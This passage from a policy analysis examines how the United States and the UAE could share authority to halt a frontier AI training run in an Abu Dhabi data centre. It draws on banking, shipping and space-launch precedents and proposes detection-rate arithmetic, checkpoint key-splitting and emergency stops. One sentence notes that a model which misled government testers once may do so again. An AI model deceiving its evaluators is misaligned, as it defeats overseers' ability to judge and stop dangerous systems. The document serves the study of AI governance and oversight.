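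In the Abu Dhabi case, the duty falls most clearly on the host. One of the pulp mills belonged to a Finnish company, but Argentina sued Uruguay, not Finland. The court's jurisdiction came from a treaty between Argentina and Uruguay, so Argentina could not have sued Finland in that case. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, also gave priority to territory. Under the commentary to its 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm, if several states have jurisdiction over an activity, the jurisdiction of the state where it takes place prevails.

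But the same articles cover activities "planned or carried out" under a state's jurisdiction, and the San Francisco developer plans and controls the run from California, so the home state also has a duty based on its own territory. The case for a duty would be weaker if the company's nationality were the only link. The UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, adopted in 2011, say that human rights law does not generally require states to regulate what their companies do abroad, though it does not generally forbid them to.

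On the better reading, both states have the duty, and each must do what its own powers allow. The UAE should know which large runs are taking place on its territory and be able to stop them. The United States should supervise the people in California and control the checkpoints they hold. A state that merely assumes the other is acting has not done enough.

It is less certain that an unproved AI risk triggers the duty at all. The pollution cases concerned physical damage, and the Commission's articles cover only harm through an activity's "physical consequences". A released pathogen would meet that limit, but a person would first have to obtain the model and decide to use it, whereas the fumes from Trail crossed the border without any further human act.

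The low probability of disaster is a smaller obstacle. The Commission's articles expressly cover a low probability of disastrous harm, and under the climate opinion, both the likelihood and the severity of harm matter. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea went further, in an opinion about states that sponsor deep-sea mining companies. It said due diligence also applies where the scientific evidence is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks". A worrying test result would fit that description well.

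Proof is harder. In *Pulp Mills*, the judges said that a precautionary approach did not shift the burden of proof to Uruguay. In the climate opinion, the judges could rely on reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose summaries governments approve line by line. But governments have not agreed on comparable evidence about what AI models can do.

Before there is a test result, the most convincing claim is that both states should have some way to find out about dangerous runs. Once the result reaches officials, a government that doesn't even investigate has a poor defence, which gives governments an incentive to avoid being told. The requirement in *Pulp Mills* to assess risky projects in advance reduces that incentive, but only if it applies to training runs.

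Enforcing the duty would be difficult. Neither the United States nor the UAE accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so a third country could sue either one there only with its consent or under a suitable treaty. A breach might allow an injured state to take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make the wrongdoer comply. Kurosaki explains that without a prior breach, a state can only apply lawful pressure, such as sanctions, or rely on the narrow plea of necessity. A neighbour that remotely disabled the Abu Dhabi cluster would have a weak case, since the run had not yet injured anyone.

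### Moving the run

A halt order that applies only in the UAE also leaves the developer free to continue elsewhere. Suppose the model has a trillion parameters and training stores 14 bytes for each: two for the weight itself, four for a more precise copy, and eight for two running averages that guide the next adjustment. The checkpoint is then 14 terabytes. Over a connection of 100 gigabits per second it would take

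14 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10^11 bits a second = 1,120 seconds,

or about 19 minutes. At a tenth of that speed it would take about three hours. It would also fit on one large hard drive. If the developer already sends a copy to California each week, it would lose at most seven days of training even if Emirati officials seized everything in the hall.

The main constraint on moving a training run is finding another cluster. If the full run takes 90 days on 100,000 chips, about 48 days of work remain after six weeks. An equally large and efficient cluster would finish in another 48 days, but one with 25,000 chips would need 192, or more than six months. The developer might also have to adapt its software to different chips or a different network. Brookings warns that training clusters are slow to rebuild once a country loses access to them.

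A halt in one country would therefore delay some developers much longer than others. A company with several large clusters could move chips from other work and resume within days. The San Francisco developer, already short of computing power at home, might wait months. Either delay could give testers enough time to examine the model, provided the developer cooperates or the officials can read the checkpoint.

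### Do developers look for weak rules?

A developer could also avoid a halt by choosing a lenient country before training starts. In *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold say they think it is relatively rare, even among digital companies, for a company to move an activity to a country with looser rules while hoping to keep selling in the stricter one. This is hardest for businesses that depend on large physical assets, because the government where the assets are can seize them.

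Training an AI model needs a very large physical asset, but the finished model is a file that the developer can offer almost anywhere. Lancieri and colleagues give Google Books as a close parallel. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair-use defence, and then offered the service in Europe. They see a similar incentive to train AI models outside the EU, because it is unclear whether EU copyright law covers training done elsewhere. The motive is plausible, but they do not name a developer that moved a training run because of it.

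The clearest evidence that companies move training runs abroad to avoid a law is Alibaba and ByteDance's training in Southeast Asia. Companies will evidently do this when the gain is large enough. But these two were looking for chips, and there is no sign that they were escaping a safety rule.

The evidence suggests that American developers build in the Gulf mostly for electricity, money and speed. Brookings also mentions large government subsidies, and the permissive rules it lists concern where companies may build. But none of the countries considered so far has a law that clearly lets officials halt a run because of what the model can do, so no developer has yet had such a law to avoid.

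By a rough calculation, a halt law could influence where a developer trains a model. Suppose the law creates a 10 per cent chance of a 30-day halt. At $2 per chip-hour, leaving 100,000 chips idle for 30 days would cost $144 million, so the expected cost is about $14 million. The same cluster might draw 140 megawatts. Electricity that was two cents per kilowatt-hour cheaper in another country would save the developer about $6 million over 90 days. The legal risk could therefore matter more than the difference in electricity prices, though both would matter much less than getting a large cluster six months sooner.

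Governments also have a reason to compete to be the host, because the host collects the investment and jobs while much of the harm from a dangerous model could fall on other countries. Lancieri and colleagues compare this with Ireland, which attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation while other EU members bore some of the cost. They warn that AI companies could play governments off against each other in a race to the bottom.

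Such a race might begin in contracts, before any country changed its laws. Investors in mines and pipelines have long asked host governments for stabilisation clauses, which can require the government to compensate them if a later law raises their costs. An AI developer could ask for the same protection against an order to halt a training run. The host government would keep its legal power to stop the run, but it might hesitate to do so if it had to pay $4.8 million a day in compensation.

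## How banking, shipping and space launch divide the same responsibility

Banks, shipping companies and rocket companies also belong to one country while operating in another, and governments have had decades to decide who supervises them. The table shows how countries usually divide this responsibility in each field, followed by the situation for the training run in Abu Dhabi.

| Activity | Who authorises it | Who inspects it | Who can stop it |
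|---|---|---|---|
| A bank's office abroad | Home and host supervisors | The host supervisor locally; the home supervisor for the whole group | The host can close the office; the home state can close the bank |
| A merchant ship | The flag state (the country that registers it) | The flag state, then port states (the countries whose ports it visits) | A port state can detain it; the flag state can withdraw its certificates |
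| A US company's rocket launch abroad | Home and host states | Home and host states | Either state |
| The run in Abu Dhabi | Nobody has to | The host can enter the hall, but would struggle to test the model | The host can stop the machines; the home state has no clear law for it |

### Banking

In June 1974 German regulators closed Herstatt, a bank in Cologne, in the middle of a trading day. It had received German marks from foreign banks but had not yet paid them the dollars it owed in return. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of large economies, responded by creating what is now the Basel Committee, where bank supervisors from different countries meet. The committee's *Report on the supervision of banks' foreign establishments* (1975), its first guidelines on sharing supervision between countries, became known as the Concordat.

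*Principles for the Supervision of Banks’ Foreign Establishments* (1983) replaced the Basel Committee's earlier guidelines. Its basic rule was that "no foreign banking establishment should escape supervision", and it divided the work according to the legal form of the foreign office. The home supervisor had the main responsibility for checking the solvency of a branch, which is part of the parent bank. The home and host supervisors shared that responsibility for a subsidiary, which is a separate company. For a joint venture, it usually fell to the supervisor in the country of incorporation. The home supervisor also had to monitor the group's worldwide business as a whole, known as consolidated supervision.

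A host country that thought a bank's home supervision inadequate was to discourage or forbid the bank's operations there, or attach conditions to them. A home supervisor that thought the host's supervision inadequate was to extend its own supervision or discourage the bank from staying in the host country. But these were guidelines that members had agreed to work towards, and they were not necessarily part of any country's law.

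The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) grew in the gaps between national regulators. The Hong Kong Commissioner of Banking's *Report by the Commissioner of Banking to HE the Governor* describes a Luxembourg holding company with two main banks, one incorporated in Luxembourg and the other in the Cayman Islands. The group's managers worked mostly from London. When it collapsed in July 1991, it had operations in over 70 countries and assets of over $20 billion, according to MEES's *Action by Regulatory Authorities Marks the End for BCC Group* (1991).

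*The Regulators*, a chapter of a US Senate report on BCCI, explains why each supervisor left the bank to others. Luxembourg did not supervise the whole group because the group did no banking there. The Cayman Islands did not regulate the banks they licensed. The Bank of England regarded BCCI as a foreign bank and therefore the responsibility of Luxembourg and the Caymans. BCCI also divided its accounts between two auditors, so neither saw the whole bank.

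Supervisors from several countries began meeting in 1988 to discuss BCCI, but this did not make them share what they knew. In spring 1990 the accountants Price Waterhouse told the Bank of England about large loan losses and evidence of fraud at BCCI. The Bank of England kept this quiet and looked for a way to save BCCI. It agreed with the government of Abu Dhabi, one of BCCI's main owners, that Abu Dhabi would guarantee the losses. It also let BCCI move its headquarters, officers and records from London to Abu Dhabi. The Bank of England withheld information from the Federal Reserve, which delayed a full American investigation by about eight months. After BCCI closed, Abu Dhabi withheld the records from British and American criminal investigators.

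John Major, then Britain's prime minister, rejected the idea that regulators were to blame for BCCI's collapse, which he attributed to "a gigantic and monstrous criminal fraud" (John Major Archive, *Mr Major's Comments on BCCI*, 1993). BCCI did commit fraud, and its representatives also lied to the Federal Reserve, but the bank would have had much more trouble hiding the fraud if one supervisor and one auditor had covered the whole group.

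A training run could go wrong in the same way even if both governments had good laws. An American agency might learn of the engineer's test result in week six and keep it from the UAE while it considered how a halt would affect an important American company. The UAE could then stop the machines but would not know of any reason to.

The Basel Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992) followed a year after the collapse. Under these standards:

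- a bank needs consent from both its home and host supervisors before it opens an office abroad, and the host should consider consenting only after the home supervisor has agreed;
- the home supervisor must receive and verify information about the whole group, and be able to block corporate structures that hinder supervision;
- each supervisor must be able to gather information from its own banks' offices in the other's territory, by visiting them or in some other satisfactory way;
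- a host that finds any of this missing may restrict the bank or keep it out.

If the home supervision is inadequate and nobody is working to improve it, the host should refuse the bank, or it can admit the bank under restrictions and supervise the local business itself. A supervisor that does nothing counts as having accepted the Concordat's division of responsibilities, so it cannot later claim that it thought someone else was responsible.

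A law journal article, *Basle Committee minimum standards* (1992), argued that the committee's minimum standards did little to improve regulation and left gaps that banks could use. The Basel Committee's *The Supervision of Cross-Border Banking* (1996) proposed ways to overcome obstacles that supervisors had met in applying the standards. The standards were not legally binding, but a country could put similar rules into its law. The United States had already done something like this with the Foreign Bank Supervision Enhancement Act of 1991, which gave the Federal Reserve authority over foreign banks' branches that individual states had mainly supervised until then.

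This arrangement is a good model for approving a training run. The UAE would not let the San Francisco developer start until an American agency had approved the plan. That agency would keep a record of all the developer's runs, so a run split between Abu Dhabi and Germany would count as a single run. American examiners could visit the data hall, and the two governments would agree in advance who would lead the tests.

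A Basel-style rule would be difficult to apply because the host must assess home supervision, and no American agency currently has the power to supervise an AI developer as a whole. The UAE would therefore have to turn the developer away or supervise the run on its own, without an experienced team of testers. This would in theory push Congress to create a supervisor, but the UAE wants the investment, and a developer turned away from Abu Dhabi can look for computers in Saudi Arabia. By contrast, the United States could set terms for foreign banks in 1991 because a large international bank could hardly do without New York.

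### Shipping

A merchant ship takes its nationality from the country that registers it, which need not be the country of its owner. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, gives the flag state the main responsibility. It must "effectively exercise its jurisdiction and control" over the ship. In particular, it has to ensure that a qualified surveyor examines the ship before registration and at intervals afterwards, that the officers are competent, and that someone investigates serious accidents. (The convention also reverses the result of the *Lotus* case. After a collision on the high seas, only the flag state or an officer's own country may now prosecute the officer.)

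If another country has clear grounds to think that a flag state is neglecting a ship, it may report this to the flag state, which must investigate. The reporting country may not simply take over the flag state's role. The convention also requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, but does not define one. In 1999, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held in *M/V "Saiga" (No. 2)* that other states cannot use the absence of such a link to deny a ship's nationality. The judges thought the requirement was meant to make flag states do their job better.

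Owners can therefore choose the flag whose terms suit them best. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands run open registries, which accept foreign owners, charge low taxes and let owners hire crews from anywhere. A registry earns fees from each ship, so it has an incentive to be lenient. There is a similar worry that countries will compete to host AI data centres by promising developers little oversight.

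In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-flagged tanker, ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. In 1982 the maritime authorities of 14 European countries signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, under which they inspect foreign ships in their own ports without requiring them to change registry. The memorandum now has 28 members, including Russia, which the others suspended in 2022.

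An inspector boards the ship and checks its certificates and general condition. If something looks wrong, the inspector examines the ship in more detail and can detain it until the crew or owner has fixed any serious defect. Member states can also refuse repeat offenders access to their ports. The inspectors apply international conventions, mainly on safety, pollution and working conditions, even if the flag state has not ratified them.

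According to the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), members carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025 and found deficiencies in 9,879 of them. They detained ships 688 times and banned 19 ships. The detention rate was 4.18 per cent of inspections, up from 4.03 per cent in 2024, and the report could not attribute the increase to any particular kind of defect.

It also ranks flags by their record over three years. This is a selection, with the detention rates worked out from its figures:

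| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

The big open registries are all on the white list, so a registry can welcome foreign owners without being negligent. The lists may be part of the reason these registries perform well. Only a ship with a white-listed flag can count as low risk and go two years or more between routine inspections, while a high-risk ship can expect one about every six months. Delays cost money, so owners have a commercial reason to avoid a bad flag.

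The system has two weaknesses that matter for AI. First, it depends on ships coming into port. The Paris MoU reports a growing problem with ships that pass through members' coastal waters without stopping, and with ships that use false flags or fraudulent certificates. Second, flag states often delegate their surveys to private firms paid by the shipowners. Three of the 32 firms on the Paris performance list are in the "low" category, and members have recently blamed such firms for more of the serious defects they find. To address the same weakness, Illinois could publish how each auditor's clients perform once its audits of AI developers begin.

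Port-style inspection would let a host country act on a training run without first judging the home state's oversight, because the host would check the run itself against a common standard. Countries could also publish a list of home states and inspect developers from the worst of them more often. SOLAS, the main safety convention for shipping, entitles a shipowner to compensation if a port state unduly detains a ship. A similar rule for false alarms might reassure the San Francisco developer, but it would make the UAE more hesitant to act.

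A port inspector who detains a ship knows what would end the detention. If the fire doors don't close, for example, the ship can sail once the crew repairs them. But a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon has no comparable defect to repair, so a government that halted its training would have to decide what the developer must do before resuming.

Unlike a ship, a training run also never has to stop at a foreign port. The closest equivalent is the sale of the finished model, which is where the EU's AI Act applies. A ship earns nothing while it is detained, but a developer that cannot sell its model in Europe can still use it in California.

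### Space launch

Article VI of the *Outer Space Treaty* of 1967 makes a state internationally responsible for its "national activities" in space, including those of private companies. It also requires "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". The treaty does not define the appropriate state, so a company from one country that launches from another may have two appropriate states. Under a separate rule, a state is liable for damage caused by launches from its territory, and a 1972 convention requires that state to pay for damage on the ground even if nobody was at fault. The host state therefore has a financial reason to ask what is on the rocket. The UAE has no comparable liability for a model that a foreign company trains in Abu Dhabi.

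American law puts much of this duty on the company. Under the U.S. Code, American citizens and companies need a licence to launch a rocket, whether inside or outside the United States. The Secretary of Transportation can suspend or immediately end a licensed launch if it would harm public safety. The same two provisions, applied to training a frontier model, would give the United States most of what it lacks in the Abu Dhabi case.

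The rule has a gap for subsidiaries. Under the eCFR's *License Application Procedures*, an American-controlled foreign company needs no American licence to launch from another country's territory, unless that country has agreed that the United States has jurisdiction. If the same rule applied to AI, the San Francisco developer could avoid the licence requirement by training through an Emirati subsidiary, unless the two governments agreed that the United States had jurisdiction.

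Rocket Lab is the closest parallel to American chips in a foreign data centre. It is an American corporation with a subsidiary in New Zealand, where it launches from the Mahia Peninsula. Morton (2016), in *Rocket Lab nearly clear for NZ space launch*, reported that the company needed both a licence from the United States and permission from New Zealand. It made its first test launch in May 2017.

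New Zealand had no space law when Rocket Lab's project began, so it started with a contract. The government had to sign one with the company before New Zealand's agreement with the United States could take effect, according to MFAT, New Zealand's foreign ministry. The first licences under a new statute came later, according to the New Zealand Law Society's *NZ Space Agency grants launch and facility licences*. The UAE could likewise write a right to halt dangerous AI training runs into its contract with each developer, without waiting for a statute.

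The *Agreement on Technology Safeguards*, which New Zealand and the United States signed in June 2016, sets out how to handle the American technology. New Zealand provides separate areas for the rockets and spacecraft, and people authorised by the US government control access to these areas around the clock. American officials may inspect them without notice. New Zealanders generally need an escort to enter, and their government may not normally open sealed containers of American equipment.

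In return, the United States must tell New Zealand in writing what each American spacecraft is for, in enough detail for New Zealand to decide whether the launch is consistent with its own laws and policies. New Zealand must refuse the launch of a third country's spacecraft if either government finds it contrary to its own laws or policies. Each government can suspend its own licences if it thinks someone has broken the agreement, and must then explain its decision to the other.

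Despite these terms, the *Arrangement relating to the Agreement on Technology Safeguards* between the governments of New Zealand and the United States allows New Zealand's police, safety inspectors, border officials and accident investigators to enter and, where necessary, seize equipment. They are to consult the United States first when they can, have Americans present except in urgent cases, and take no more photographs than they need. Each side appoints liaison officers so that officials know whom to call.

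Most of this could apply to a data hall with little change. The UAE would keep the right to enter and secure the disks, with American staff present to protect the model. The United States could inspect without warning, which would give it the physical access it lacks now. Instead of describing a spacecraft's function, the United States would tell the UAE the expected scale of the run, the tests planned during it and the results that would stop it.

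The arrangement with New Zealand has worked when launches failed. After a failure in May 2021, both countries left Rocket Lab's licences in place while their regulators consulted about public safety, according to the NZ Herald. After another failure in September 2023, Rocket Lab announced in October that the American regulator had authorised it to resume launches from New Zealand (SatNews' *FAA authorizes Rocket Lab to resume launches from New Zealand* (2023)). An American agency was in effect deciding when a launch site in New Zealand could reopen, which New Zealand had accepted in advance.

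It is less clear how much New Zealand's own check on payloads adds. The Spinoff reports that four out of five Rocket Lab launches from Mahia involve military payloads. Before New Zealand passed its space law, its space agency advised the minister that the words "non-military" might rule out valuable foreign customers. An official later told the Gisborne Herald that the current policy would not exclude any payload the country had already approved. Even if every approval was sound, a small host country with one very important launch company will find it hard to say no to that company, and the UAE might find it hard to say no to a large American developer.

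The worst failure of dual control involved a launch from another country. In December 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses satellites' use of radio, refused an application from Swarm Technologies, a Californian company, for four very small satellites because it was concerned that they would be hard to track. ARRL's *FCC Reaches $900,000 Settlement in Unauthorized Satellite Launch Case* recounts that Swarm launched them from India the next month anyway. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Move fast and break things,’ satellite edition* (2018) says the rocket belonged to the Indian government. Swarm paid a $900,000 penalty, but only after the satellites were in orbit.

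The United States refused permission for radio use, which is not quite the same as refusing the launch, but the case still shows why the order of consent in the Basel standards is useful. If India had required proof of American approval before loading the satellites, they would have stayed on the ground. A data centre could likewise ask for proof of approval from the developer's home state before giving the developer access to the chips.

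### Copies, timing and standards

A port officer can keep a ship at the quay, and a launch site can keep a rocket on the pad. Either step is normally enough to stop the voyage or launch, because there is only one such ship or rocket. A training checkpoint is easy to copy and can be in two countries at once, so an agreement modelled on shipping or space launch would have to cover every copy, including those in the developer's home state.

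Money, like a checkpoint, can be moved abroad in seconds, but another bank has to accept the transfer and record it. When regulators freeze an account, they can tell other banks not to deal with it. A developer can resume training from a checkpoint on any suitable cluster without anyone else having to recognize it. The nearest equivalent to the other banks is the small number of companies that operate large clusters, which could refuse to resume a run that a government had halted. Their refusal wouldn't stop a developer that owns enough chips to resume the run itself.

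Space launch regulators know when the dangerous moment will come, so they can finish their work before the countdown. Training is more like banking. A sound bank can become dangerous while it operates, so supervisors keep examining banks after licensing them. Six weeks into a training run, a licence obtained beforehand would matter less than a duty on the developer to test the model at fixed points and share the results.

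The technical standards are the hardest part to copy. American launch regulators check whether a launch would cause more than 0.0001 expected casualties among the public, or one casualty per 10,000 launches. New Zealand can accept some foreign authorisations as partial evidence for its own licence, according to MBIE's *Launch licences and facility licences*. Port officers apply detailed conventions, and bank supervisors have common rules on capital. Two governments that disagree about a ship, a bank or a rocket are measuring roughly the same thing, but they have no comparable measure of what an AI model can do.

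Banking suggests that governments can divide responsibility before they agree on a technical standard. The Concordat set out who should supervise a foreign bank in 1975, but the Basel Committee did not agree on a common minimum for banks' capital until 1988. The United States and the UAE could likewise decide who must report a training run, who may enter the data hall and who leads the tests while specialists still disagree about where to set the trigger.

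## Agreements that could divide the authority

The United States and the UAE would first have to agree on who can order the San Francisco developer's run to stop. Several rules could work, and they could lead to different results in week six.

Under one rule, the home state decides and the host carries out the decision. An American agency would examine the engineer's result and, if it found that the model had reached the trigger, tell the developer to end the run. If the developer refused, the agency would send its finding to Emirati officials, who would shut down the cluster without re-examining the evidence. Courts in EU countries similarly enforce each other's arrest warrants, which they can refuse only on limited grounds. This rule gives the decision to the government with the best evidence, but the run continues if that government wants to protect its own company.

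If the host country decides, the UAE can act on the machines at once, and everyone knows which government is responsible for each data hall. But the UAE would have much weaker evidence for judging the run, and a run split between Abu Dhabi and Germany would have two decision-makers, each assessing half of it. Unless the United States promised to stop the developer from resuming in California, the Emirati decision might only interrupt the training.

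If the cloud provider's home state decided, the United States would have authority in this case, as it would under the home-state rule, because the provider is American. If the developer were French, the United States would be assessing a French model on computers in the UAE, largely from billing records. If Core42, an Emirati company, ran the computers, the UAE would decide instead. A developer could choose which country assesses its run by choosing its cloud company, so provider states are better suited to reporting runs and carrying out halt orders than to deciding.

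The two governments could also share the decision, so that either may halt the run or both must agree to halt it.

### The arithmetic of sharing the decision

Suppose that each of the two governments detects a real trigger 80 per cent of the time and raises a false alarm on 10 per cent of harmless runs, and that their errors are independent.

If either government may halt a run alone, a dangerous run continues only when both miss the trigger, which happens 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Detection therefore rises to 96 per cent. False alarms also rise, to 19 per cent, because both governments clear a harmless run only 81 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9). If both must agree to halt a run, detection falls to 64 per cent (0.8 × 0.8) and false alarms fall to 1 per cent (0.1 × 0.1).

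The table applies these rates to 2,000 runs, of which 100 have really reached a trigger.

| Rule | Dangerous runs halted | Dangerous runs missed | Harmless runs halted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One government decides | 80 | 20 | 190 |
| Either may halt | 96 | 4 | 361 |
| Both must agree to halt | 64 | 36 | 19 |

Letting either government halt a run stops 32 more dangerous runs than requiring both to agree, but it also stops 342 more harmless ones. It is the better rule if missing a dangerous run costs more than about 11 times as much as stopping a harmless one. That break-even point is about $1.5 billion, using the earlier estimate of $144 million for a 30-day halt. Not every missed dangerous run would lead to disaster, but if the possible disaster would cost $1 trillion, a one in 650 chance of it is enough to justify letting either government halt the run.

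The answer depends heavily on how common dangerous runs are. If only one run in 1,000 had reached a trigger, the break-even point would be about $81 billion.

It also depends on whether the two governments make mistakes independently, which is doubtful. Both would get most of their evidence from the developer. If the developer asked the model the wrong questions, both would read the same reassuring report. If they always reach the same conclusion, every rule gives 80 per cent detection and 10 per cent false alarms. If they reach the same conclusion from shared evidence half the time and judge independently the other half, letting either government halt a run gives 88 per cent detection and 14.5 per cent false alarms, while requiring both to agree gives 72 per cent detection and 5.5 per cent false alarms.

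A second government adds much less protection if it only reads the first government's file. It needs evidence of its own, which might come from tasks its inspectors chose or from a different team of testers.

### Stopping alone and resuming together

Another rule would let either government halt the run but require both to agree before it resumes. The halt would give them time for a longer examination. Suppose each government's longer examination catches 95 per cent of real triggers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless models, and that the two governments' results are again independent.

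A dangerous run that had been halted would resume only if both governments cleared it, which would happen 0.25 per cent of the time. About 95.8 per cent of all dangerous runs would therefore stay stopped. The initial halt would also stop 19 per cent of harmless runs, and in 9.75 per cent of those cases at least one government would then fail to clear the model. Only about 1.9 per cent of harmless runs would stay stopped, but another 17 per cent would be delayed. The real results would probably be worse, because a model that misled a government once is more likely to mislead it again.

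A government could abuse its power to block resumption. For example, the UAE might withhold consent until the United States promised it more chips. A deadline alone does not solve this. If the run restarts automatically when the deadline passes, a government that wants it to continue can delay the tests until then. If the run stays stopped, a government can still withhold consent to win concessions.

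An outside assessor, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, could decide when the two governments disagree. If the assessor were as accurate as the governments and equally independent, a halted dangerous run would resume about 0.7 per cent of the time, up from 0.25 per cent without the assessor. But the share of wrongly halted runs that stay stopped would fall from 9.75 per cent to about 0.7 per cent. For the Abu Dhabi run, this looks like the best of these rules, provided the assessor can see the raw test results.

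### Certifying whole countries

Published proposals for international agreements seldom state directly which country would have this authority. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries' oversight of AI, rather than individual companies or projects. The idea comes partly from civil aviation, where a UN agency audits each country's oversight of its airlines, and other countries can turn away planes from countries that fall short.

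Under one possible standard, a certified country would license AI companies, models trained with more than about 10^24 FLOP, and data centres with more than about 1,000 high-end chips. A licensed data centre could not supply computing power to an unlicensed company or project.

In the invented case, the United States would license the developer and the UAE would license the data centre. If the United States withdrew the developer's licence in week six, the data centre would have to cut the developer off or risk its own licence. This would work much like the rule that the home state decides and the host carries out the decision.

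The proposal is less clear about who would license the run itself. Companies would submit their plans to "domestic regulators", which could mean American regulators, because the company is American, or Emirati regulators, because the computers are in Abu Dhabi. The company's home state seems more likely, because Trager and colleagues want governments to oversee their own firms. A country without enough experts could ask the international organisation to monitor companies for it, but the home state would still impose the penalties.

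Suppose the UAE is outside the system and the San Francisco developer trains there anyway. Participating countries would refuse to import products that relied on AI trained in an uncertified country, and could stop exporting chips to the UAE. These measures would make the Abu Dhabi cluster much less attractive, but they would not stop a run on chips already there. They would also have little effect on a developer that used the model only for its own research.

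To get countries to enforce it, the proposal could require each one to put the trade restrictions into its own law before receiving a certificate. A government that wanted to go easy on an uncertified country would then have to change its law, whereas under most agreements it could do nothing. The proposal acknowledges that this could also make the system fragile, because if one large market left, others might follow.

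### A treaty led by the United States and China

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit which argues that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares the draft with the nuclear non-proliferation agreements.

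The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The run in Abu Dhabi would pass that limit on its first day, so the treaty would forbid it regardless of how the model performed in tests. Who decides would matter for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, which the draft allows under supervision.

Article I requires each party to prevent the development of superintelligence within its "borders and jurisdictions". The UAE has this duty because the computers are on its territory, and the United States has it because the company and its engineers are in California. Article IV requires a party to report a supervised run before the run starts if the party or "any entity within its jurisdiction" is responsible for it. The draft's definitions do not include jurisdiction, and Article IV does not specify which country reports when both have jurisdiction.

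The commentary on Article VIII, which restricts AI research, addresses the problem more directly. In its example, a company in one country has an employee in another who remotely operates chips in a third, and each state is responsible for stopping the activity on its own territory. The article also forbids states from funding, hosting or providing chips for prohibited research, so it covers the state that supplies the chips. A similar sentence in the article on training would remove most of the doubt about the Abu Dhabi case.

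Before a supervised run could start, American and Chinese inspectors in the data hall would both have to approve it in writing. An international technical body could then demand checkpoints and pause the run if it saw worrying abilities. But the United States and China could each veto that body's decisions, so the draft, read literally, would let the United States block a pause on its own company's run. The UAE would have no vote on the international decision, though it could still stop the run under its own law.

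If the UAE had not joined the treaty, the United States would still be obliged not to permit its developer's run. That would probably be enough to stop a developer whose engineers were in California. The inspectors would have no right to enter the hall, and sales of AI chips to the UAE would face a presumption of denial.

If all this failed, Article XII would allow "Protective Actions" against both parties and non-parties, including cyber operations and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. The draft justifies these actions as self-defence, which is a weak basis for attacking a country that has not joined. A treaty cannot take away a non-member's rights, and the UN Charter allows self-defence in response to an armed attack. A training run is not an armed attack, and most governments would probably agree.

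### What governments have agreed so far

Existing official texts are much less specific. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI sets out principles for countries to put into their own law. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), it lets them choose how to deal with private companies. The convention also generally exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, so it would do little about a model still in training.

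More than eighty states and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration of the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi. The most relevant summit text is a set of voluntary commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves. G42, the landlord in the invented case, made this promise, but its tenant might not have.

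In September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its message as "police yourselves". An accord between a government and its own companies gives a foreign country that hosts the computers no say in stopping a training run.

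The White House has also taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. In any agreement between Washington and Abu Dhabi, a similar hotline would be the easiest part to set up.

There may be relevant unpublished terms. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves out defence and national-security instruments partly because outsiders often cannot tell whether an instrument is unpublished or does not exist.

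### An agreement for the Abu Dhabi run

A bilateral agreement could be much shorter than the MIRI draft. It would first require the developer to send both governments the same declaration, perhaps thirty days before training. The declaration would list every site, cloud provider and stage of the run, the expected FLOP, the planned tests and the results that would trigger a halt. The MIRI draft would also require all the training code and data, but the UAE does not need these to know what is happening on its territory.

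The agreement would then name a lead assessor, so that neither government could assume the other was doing the tests. The American testing centre, CAISI, would be the sensible lead for the San Francisco developer, with Emirati inspectors choosing some of the tasks. The American and British institutes have already worked together in this way, for example on OpenAI's o1 model in 2024. The agreement should also name a replacement in case the lead assessor loses its staff or access.

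The assessor needs checkpoints that it can open. Keeping one a week for 13 weeks, at 14 terabytes each, would take only 182 terabytes of storage. The developer could encrypt the checkpoints and split the key into three parts, keeping one and giving the others to the American and Emirati agencies. Any two parts would open the files, so the two governments could open a checkpoint together if the developer refused to cooperate. The UAE could not open one alone, so it could not use an inspection to take a copy in secret.

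Deadlines have to suit the speed of training. Under the MIRI draft, a government accused of breaking the treaty has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. In five days, the Abu Dhabi cluster would perform about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, more than the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. It would be better if the developer reported the engineer's result to both governments within 12 hours and either government could stop the run while they discussed it.

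That emergency stop might last 14 days and cost about $67 million in idle chips. It would have to apply in both countries. If the UAE stopped the cluster, the United States would order the developer not to resume from a copy in California. If the United States ordered a halt, the UAE would make sure nobody in Abu Dhabi continued the run. After 14 days, the run could resume if both governments consented. If the two disagreed, the outside assessor's consent would be enough.

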